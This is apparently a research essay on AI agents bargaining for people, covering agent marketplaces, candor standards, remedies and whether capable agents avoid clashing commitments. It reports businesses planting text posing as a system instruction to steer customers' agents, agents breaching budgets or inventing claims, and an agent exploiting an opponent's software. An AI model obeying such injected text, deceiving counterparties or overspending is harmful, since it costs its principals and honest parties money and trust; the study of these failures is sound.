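When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the listed businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better as a result.

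Bansal and colleagues also had businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. Some restaurants claimed awards they had never won or invented satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at their rivals. In the crudest attempts, a restaurant's description included text posing as a system instruction to choose it. The team reports vulnerabilities across the models. A business that wins this way takes money from customers and honest competitors without creating any value.

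### What an agent owes the other side

In October 2026, journalists reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how an agent should get the best deal for its principal without taking unfair advantage of the other party. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön* ("AI will negotiate your salary"), credits the story to the Financial Times, which had spoken to two people with inside knowledge. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* ("AI agents negotiate in your place"), gives the example of two agents settling the price of a used bicycle without consulting their principals again. The reports are evidence that Anthropic was looking into the question, but not that it has adopted any rule.

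The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers offer a partial answer. They forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact to the other side, but the commentary ordinarily exempts statements about what settlement a client would accept. By that standard, a buyer's agent with a $70 limit could say "I can't go above $50", but it could not invent a rival seller. The standard doesn't entitle the other side to a good price, so the owner of the folding bike could not complain about the $38 price alone, even though the buyer's agent had advertised that the buyer could spend up to $100.

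That standard suits two lawyers, who both know that a "final offer" often isn't final, better than it suits unequal agents, because a weak agent may believe everything it is told. Agents also make things up without any plan to deceive. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into its new place. That invention was harmless, but a false claim about a bike's brakes could put the buyer in danger.

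A stricter standard could bar agents from exploiting flaws in an opponent's software, as one entrant in the MIT competition did to extract private bargaining positions. It could also bar a seller's agent from charging more than the list price because a buyer's agent has revealed a large budget. Both rules would still allow ordinary haggling, and an auditor could check the second by comparing each sale price with the list price.

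A duty to bargain less hard against weaker agents is harder to justify. If the buyer's agent offers a weak seller $55 when it could have paid $45, its principal loses $10 without having agreed to it. People would soon prefer agents that didn't do this. Some might also make a strong agent act weak to get better terms.

Developers have a conflict of interest that most lawyers avoid. A law firm would not normally represent both the buyer and the seller in a negotiation, but in Project Deal Claude represented everyone. A developer that sells a stronger model to one side gives the other side a reason to buy it too. The developer also decides how candid its agents are in millions of negotiations at once, which affects who gains far more than any one lawyer's candor could.

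### Remedies and the objections to them

Equal access to good agents is the most direct remedy. If everyone in Project Deal had used Opus, the price advantages would have nearly cancelled out. But bargaining strength also comes from information. Kern points out that a car dealer controls which prices it discloses and through which channels, so a dealer that withholds prices may still have an advantage over a buyer with an excellent agent. Someone would also have to pay for the agents. A dealer that gains $2.68 on each of 10,000 sales can spend up to $26,800 on a better agent, whereas a person selling one old bike has little reason to spend even $3.

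Disclosure could mean labeling each agent with the model it runs on, so that the other side can see it. Honest labels might warn people with weak agents that they are outmatched, but would also show strong agents which opponents they could exploit. Informing only the agent's own principal would be safer, for instance by reporting what similar items sold for. That works for a new phone, but a broken ten-year-old folding bike has few comparable sales. People also may not act on the information, since Project Deal's volunteers saw all their results and still rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

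Spending limits are more reliable when the payment system enforces them, because they then hold even if the agent forgets them or finds reasons to exceed them. Google's payment protocol for agents, developed with more than 60 organisations, uses cryptographically signed "Mandates" to authorise payments. A system that rejected any payment above a signed limit would have prevented every budget breach that Zhu, Sun and colleagues recorded, but not the overpayment within budget that affected buyers with more money.

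A principal could give the agent a lower target and keep the true limit in the payment system, where the agent can't reveal it, but some worthwhile deals would then fail. If the bicycle's buyer would pay $70 but tells his agent $55, the agent will reject a seller who needs $60, and the two people will lose a surplus of $10.

Human approval before each purchase would have stopped the duplicate snowboard purchase. Anthropic says its market, which had no such check, is not a model for real deployment. But approval uses some of the time agents are meant to save, and it probably wouldn't have helped the bike's owner, who couldn't have known during the talks that another agent could get $65.

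**Changing the rules of the market** could make bargaining skill matter less. A platform could hold offers until several have arrived, so that a fast reply is no longer an advantage. The platform would have to keep that number small, because some agents handled long lists badly. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agent markets could worsen inequality, and they consider auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources.

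In one common kind of auction, buyers submit sealed bids and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If three people would pay $70, $60 and $45 for the bicycle, the first gets it for $60. Each does best by bidding the most they would pay, because their bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do. A simple agent can follow that strategy as well as a highly capable one. However, the auction needs at least two serious bidders to set a fair price, and it still favours people with more money. A supplier with only one possible customer would still have to haggle.

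## Whether more capable agents will reach agreement without special research

If everyone had an equally good agent, most of the price differences between strong and weak bargainers would disappear. But two strong agents could still fail to agree, and the case for a separate research area largely depends on why. If agents fail because they reason badly, developers will fix the problem as they build better models. But if two excellent reasoners can each have good reason to commit to a demand the other will refuse, some disputes will keep ending badly until someone finds a remedy.

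### Stronger models and supply contracts

The best evidence that the problem goes away as models become more capable comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), which reports on 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

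With high demand, the best order is 80 units, which brings in about $4,560 on average and costs $2,400 to make, so the surplus is about $2,160. With low demand, the best order is 40 units and the surplus is about $960. A high-demand buyer may therefore pretend demand is low to pay less.

The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both know how much each side loses by waiting. Liang and Xu compared them with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly as offers arrive. In this equilibrium, if the buyer moves first, its order reveals the true demand and the parties agree at once. If the seller moves first, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A refusal reveals that demand is low, and the parties agree on the buyer's counteroffer in the second round. Agreement in this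 equilibrium takes 1.25 rounds on average.

In the main test, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with copies of themselves 240 times. Efficiency in the table is the surplus the agents obtained as a share of the largest possible surplus. An irrational contract is one on which at least one side expects to lose money.

| Model tier | Deal rate | Rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency after the cost of delay | Irrational contracts |
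|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | – |

The better models almost eliminated both failed deals and losing contracts. Most of the losing contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models without a reasoning mode. Usually, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Flagship models also reached a deal in all 1,440 negotiations with flagship models from other companies, so their success did not depend on negotiating with copies of themselves.

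Greater capability did not reduce delay. Flagship models took the most rounds, and after a penalty for delay they did no better than the baseline models. Liang and Xu treat that penalty as a stress test, since a round of messages takes seconds. Delay would matter more if a manager had to approve every offer.

More importantly, a worthwhile deal existed in every negotiation, and both sides knew it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers cases where the parties can't be sure of that, so the high deal rates don't show that capable agents avoid the loss it describes.

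Principals also had a reason to send agents more willing to hold out than they were themselves. When a deal actually kept 70% of its value for the seller after each round of waiting, seven of the nine models earned the most when told it kept 90%. Liang and Xu varied one side's instructions at a time and left the case where both principals choose their instructions strategically for later work.

### Small models that ignore their bargaining power

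Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, concluded that negotiating ability "does not improve with better models". They had copies of a model negotiate the price of a house listed at $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000. The LLM buyers anchored their offers at $225,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at that price, partly because their sellers often revealed their limits.

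To compare how the parties conceded, the team fitted a curve to each side's offers:

offer = d + b × tanh(a × turn − c).

Here d is the anchor, b is half the distance the bargainer is willing to move, a is the pace, and c sets when the fastest concessions come. That fast stretch lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. It took up about 36% of the negotiation for human buyers and almost all of it for GPT-4.1-mini buyers. The models also adapted poorly to bargaining power. Shah and colleagues created six situations by changing the parties' time pressure and outside options. When GPT-4o-mini had details about the house, its median price stayed at $225,000 in all six.

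The four models, o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, are all small and come from one developer, so the comparison is poor evidence about what better models can do. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest efficiency of the nine models in the supply-contract study. The house sales are better evidence of a weakness in some small models, which was more in setting prices than in reaching agreement.

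### When looking first costs more than a clash

Unlike these agents, the ones in DiGiovanni's model can bind themselves to a demand. They also have no private information, so neither bluffing nor mistrust can explain a failure to agree. He argues that capable agents could still bind themselves to incompatible demands, because each obvious way of preventing this can fail.

The simplest precaution is to look at the other side's program before committing to a demand. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a resource worth 100, and Alice has registered her program on a server that both trust. Bob thinks there is a 70% chance that her program would accept 40 if he locked in a demand for 60, and a 30% chance that it would demand 60 regardless. If their demands conflict, each gets 10.

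If looking at Alice's program had no effect on her demand, Bob should look. He could ask for 60 when the program would give way and settle for 40 when it wouldn't. But Alice can expect that anyone who looks plans to adapt to what he sees, so she has a reason to add a clause that demands 60 from anyone who has looked.

| Bob's choice | Her program would give way (70%) | Her program would insist (30%) | Bob's average |
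|---|---|---|---|
| Look, with no penalty for looking | 60 | 40 | 54 |
| Look, when her program penalises looking | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Commit to 60 without looking | 60 | 10 | 45 |

With the clause in place, Bob does better by committing blindly, even though he accepts a 30% risk of conflict. In general, if a successful blind demand brings him b, looking brings him l and conflict leaves him with c, he should commit blindly whenever the chance of a clash is below

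(b − l) / (b − c).

Here the threshold is 20/50, or 40%. If conflict left him with −100, it would fall to 12.5%. A worse conflict outcome makes blind commitment less attractive but doesn't remove the temptation. Alice faces the same choice, and if both commit blindly to 60, they end up with 20 between them instead of 100.

Bob could instead have his program demand 60 and drop to 40 if the demands clash. Alice's program can read this too, and can demand 60 from any program that gives way, which leaves Bob with 40 again. The renegotiation programs used for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) avoid this problem because an opponent that raises its demand against them forfeits the renegotiation.

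### Agents that think alike

Alice and Bob might also rely on their similarity. If each believes the other reasons the same way, each can treat its own choice as evidence of the other's, and both can settle on 50.

For this to work, the agents need to share more than a theory of rational choice. They also have to see the dispute in the same way, notice the same evidence and use the same reasoning shortcuts. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a resource worth 100. Alice splits it equally and asks for 50. Bob first repays his development costs of 20 and then splits the remaining 80 equally, so he asks for 60. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, but their demands add up to 110, which is more than the resource is worth.

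Current models often fail at an easier version of this task, in which both players want the same result. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether two copies of the same model, given different roles in a game, would choose the same convention without arranging it beforehand. They often didn't, and changing the game's description could change their choices even when the payoffs stayed the same.

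Thinking alike can even make coordination worse when agents need to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two resources, A and B, or waited. A group completed all eight jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. When all the agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts, those running on a model called Sol tended to make the same choice. In 17 of 24 groups, all nine chose A and completed six jobs, and the other seven groups completed two to four. When each agent in a group saw a different number, nine of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs. Two identical scheduling assistants that each insist on their own slot have the same problem, though a shared rule for breaking ties would solve it.

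### Whether good reasoners can predict each other

DiGiovanni has answered several arguments that capable agents would predict each other well enough to reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent would gain if it alone changed strategy.

One reason to expect more capable agents to reach agreement without special research is that they can learn from each other's past behaviour. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that, under certain assumptions about their initial beliefs, rational players who repeat a game learn to predict each other and end up close to an equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that a record of smaller disputes may be a poor guide to one with much more at stake, especially if the agents have since changed their views of one another. This objection is persuasive for a rare confrontation between powerful AIs, but much less so for purchasing agents that make thousands of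 similar deals.

Agents could end up in conflict even if they knew the odds perfectly. Suppose a quarter of agents lock in a demand for 60 out of 100, the rest stay flexible, and nobody knows which kind they will meet. Two flexible agents get 50 each. When a locked-in agent meets a flexible one, they get 60 and 40. Two locked-in agents end up in conflict and get 10 each. Both kinds average 47.5, so no agent gains by switching, and this is an equilibrium even though one dispute in 16 ends in conflict.

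Another argument is that a rational agent can predict other rational agents by asking what it would do in their place. He replies that agents can reason differently without being irrational, so they may form several clusters and predict only the agents in their own cluster. If he is right, agents from different developers should clash more than copies of the same agent do. Cobben and colleagues found lower scores when different models played together, but the rival flagship models in the supply-contract study always agreed. The results may differ because Cobben's players had to choose without seeing each other's moves, while the flagship models could answer each offer.

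He also disputes that real behaviour follows the equilibrium. People do depart from it. *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a summary of the work by Cobben and colleagues, puts human cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas at 40% to 60%, compared with zero in the single-round equilibrium. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had LLM agents share network capacity and decide how much competing firms should produce. The agents tended to cooperate instead of settling into the equilibrium when they played several rounds and their instructions presented the game as one where everyone could gain.

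These departures were towards cooperation, so they weaken the prediction of a Nash equilibrium without supporting one of conflict. In *CoopEval*, recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas, as the equilibrium requires. Its abstract cites earlier findings that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. If that pattern holds in bargaining, greater capability alone will not lead agents to agree.

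### Separate agents and shared resources

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where users wanted different things from a shared resource. The scenarios covered a token budget for computing jobs, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. The study compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had an agent and the agents could message one another.

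The table gives the results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

With separate agents, Opus 5 did better than the smaller Sonnet 5 in all three settings. But in two of them, switching from one agent to separate agents lowered Opus's performance more than Sonnet's, so using a stronger model did not remove the disadvantage of separate representation.

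Few of these failures look like conflicts between demands. With the token budget, agents often did nothing. As teams grew from four to 16 members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, at least 94% of teams that placed an order had sent the user's special request to the agent that placed it. But that agent had received the message by the time it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. In the other cases, the agent committed before the request reached it, like the AIs that each lock in 60% before they can verify the other's demand.

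Simple fixes worked well. When the team blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed orders succeeded, compared with 46% when the team just reran them. At the clinic, three written instructions raised Opus 5's separate agents from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

Ordinary engineering may therefore be enough where a platform's operator can change its rules. But Paliskara and colleagues caution that shared workspaces may have no team leader or added guidance. AIs negotiating for two governments would have no platform owner to block a hasty commitment.

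### Models that read each other's strategies

Experiments in which agents read each other's strategies come closer to DiGiovanni's model. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) began by testing whether models understand strategies written as code. The models were shown 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. With comments and class names that hinted at the answer removed, o4-mini was correct 88% of the time.

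Copies of Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game against each other, with nine chances to revise after seeing the opponent's code. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. Players didn't have to choose between rival ways of dividing a gain in either game, and they could rewrite a program that had done badly, which an agent with a binding commitment couldn't do.

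*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tests strategies written in plain language. In each round, Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' strategies and applies one of them to decide whether that player splits a sum evenly or keeps it all. Every strategy plays both the deciding and the receiving role. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters generally did best. One strategy, Mirror, shares only with strategies that would share with it. When two copies of Mirror meet, both sharing and taking are consistent with this rule, and Claude chose to share.

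Two other cooperative strategies took everything from each other. "Cooperation coalition" punishes players who are generous to exploiters. "Chivalry" treats each opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares. Cooperation coalition takes from players who always share, so Chivalry takes from it in return. In this small example, the strategies clashed over how to treat a third party even though each one's full text was available to the other. But Claude only applied the strategies, so the clash isn't evidence that capable models would choose them.

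Researchers have also begun to test remedies. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) says its authors knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals or SPIs. The study compared ways of making a model respond to threats against a surrogate goal as it would to ordinary threats. Fine-tuning a model on its own text worked better than fine-tuning it on text from a more powerful model. The study does not show how often agents would need such a remedy.

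The Center on Long-Term Risk's planned evaluations could help with that, but DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* links to only one preliminary example. The center's *Measurement Research Agenda* also lists two helpful abilities to look for: finding solutions that benefit everyone and designing safeguards such as surrogate goals.

### A test with commitments that bind

Price haggling can't settle the dispute between people who expect capable agents always to agree and people who fear clashing commitments, because both groups should predict deal rates close to 100%. An agent that refuses $50 can usually accept $52 on the next turn, each agent sees an offer before answering it, and if a deal fails, the agents lose only the gain they would have made. The best models already reach deal rates that high, which gives neither group much reason to change its mind.

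A better test would have two models divide 100 points by registering programs on a server that enforces them. In one version, the agents could revise their programs until both were satisfied. In another, the first registration would be final, and neither agent could read the other's program until some time afterward. Researchers would pair agents from different developers and repeat the test with each new generation of models. If clashes disappeared in both versions as models improved, they probably came from a lack of skill. If they disappeared only when agents could revise their programs, DiGiovanni's explanation would look much stronger.

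Researchers could also test DiGiovanni's mechanism directly by letting agents inspect the opponent's program before registering their own. The server would report who had looked to the opponent's program in half of the runs and keep it secret in the other half. Bob's average from looking is 54 when Alice's program can't penalise it and 40 when it does, so agents that reason as DiGiovanni expects should look less often when the server reports it. Lowering the payoffs from conflict should reduce blind commitments without eliminating them.

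Models trained to be agreeable might ask for 50 every time. The test should therefore include agents trained to maximise their own share, since many principals would want to send such agents.
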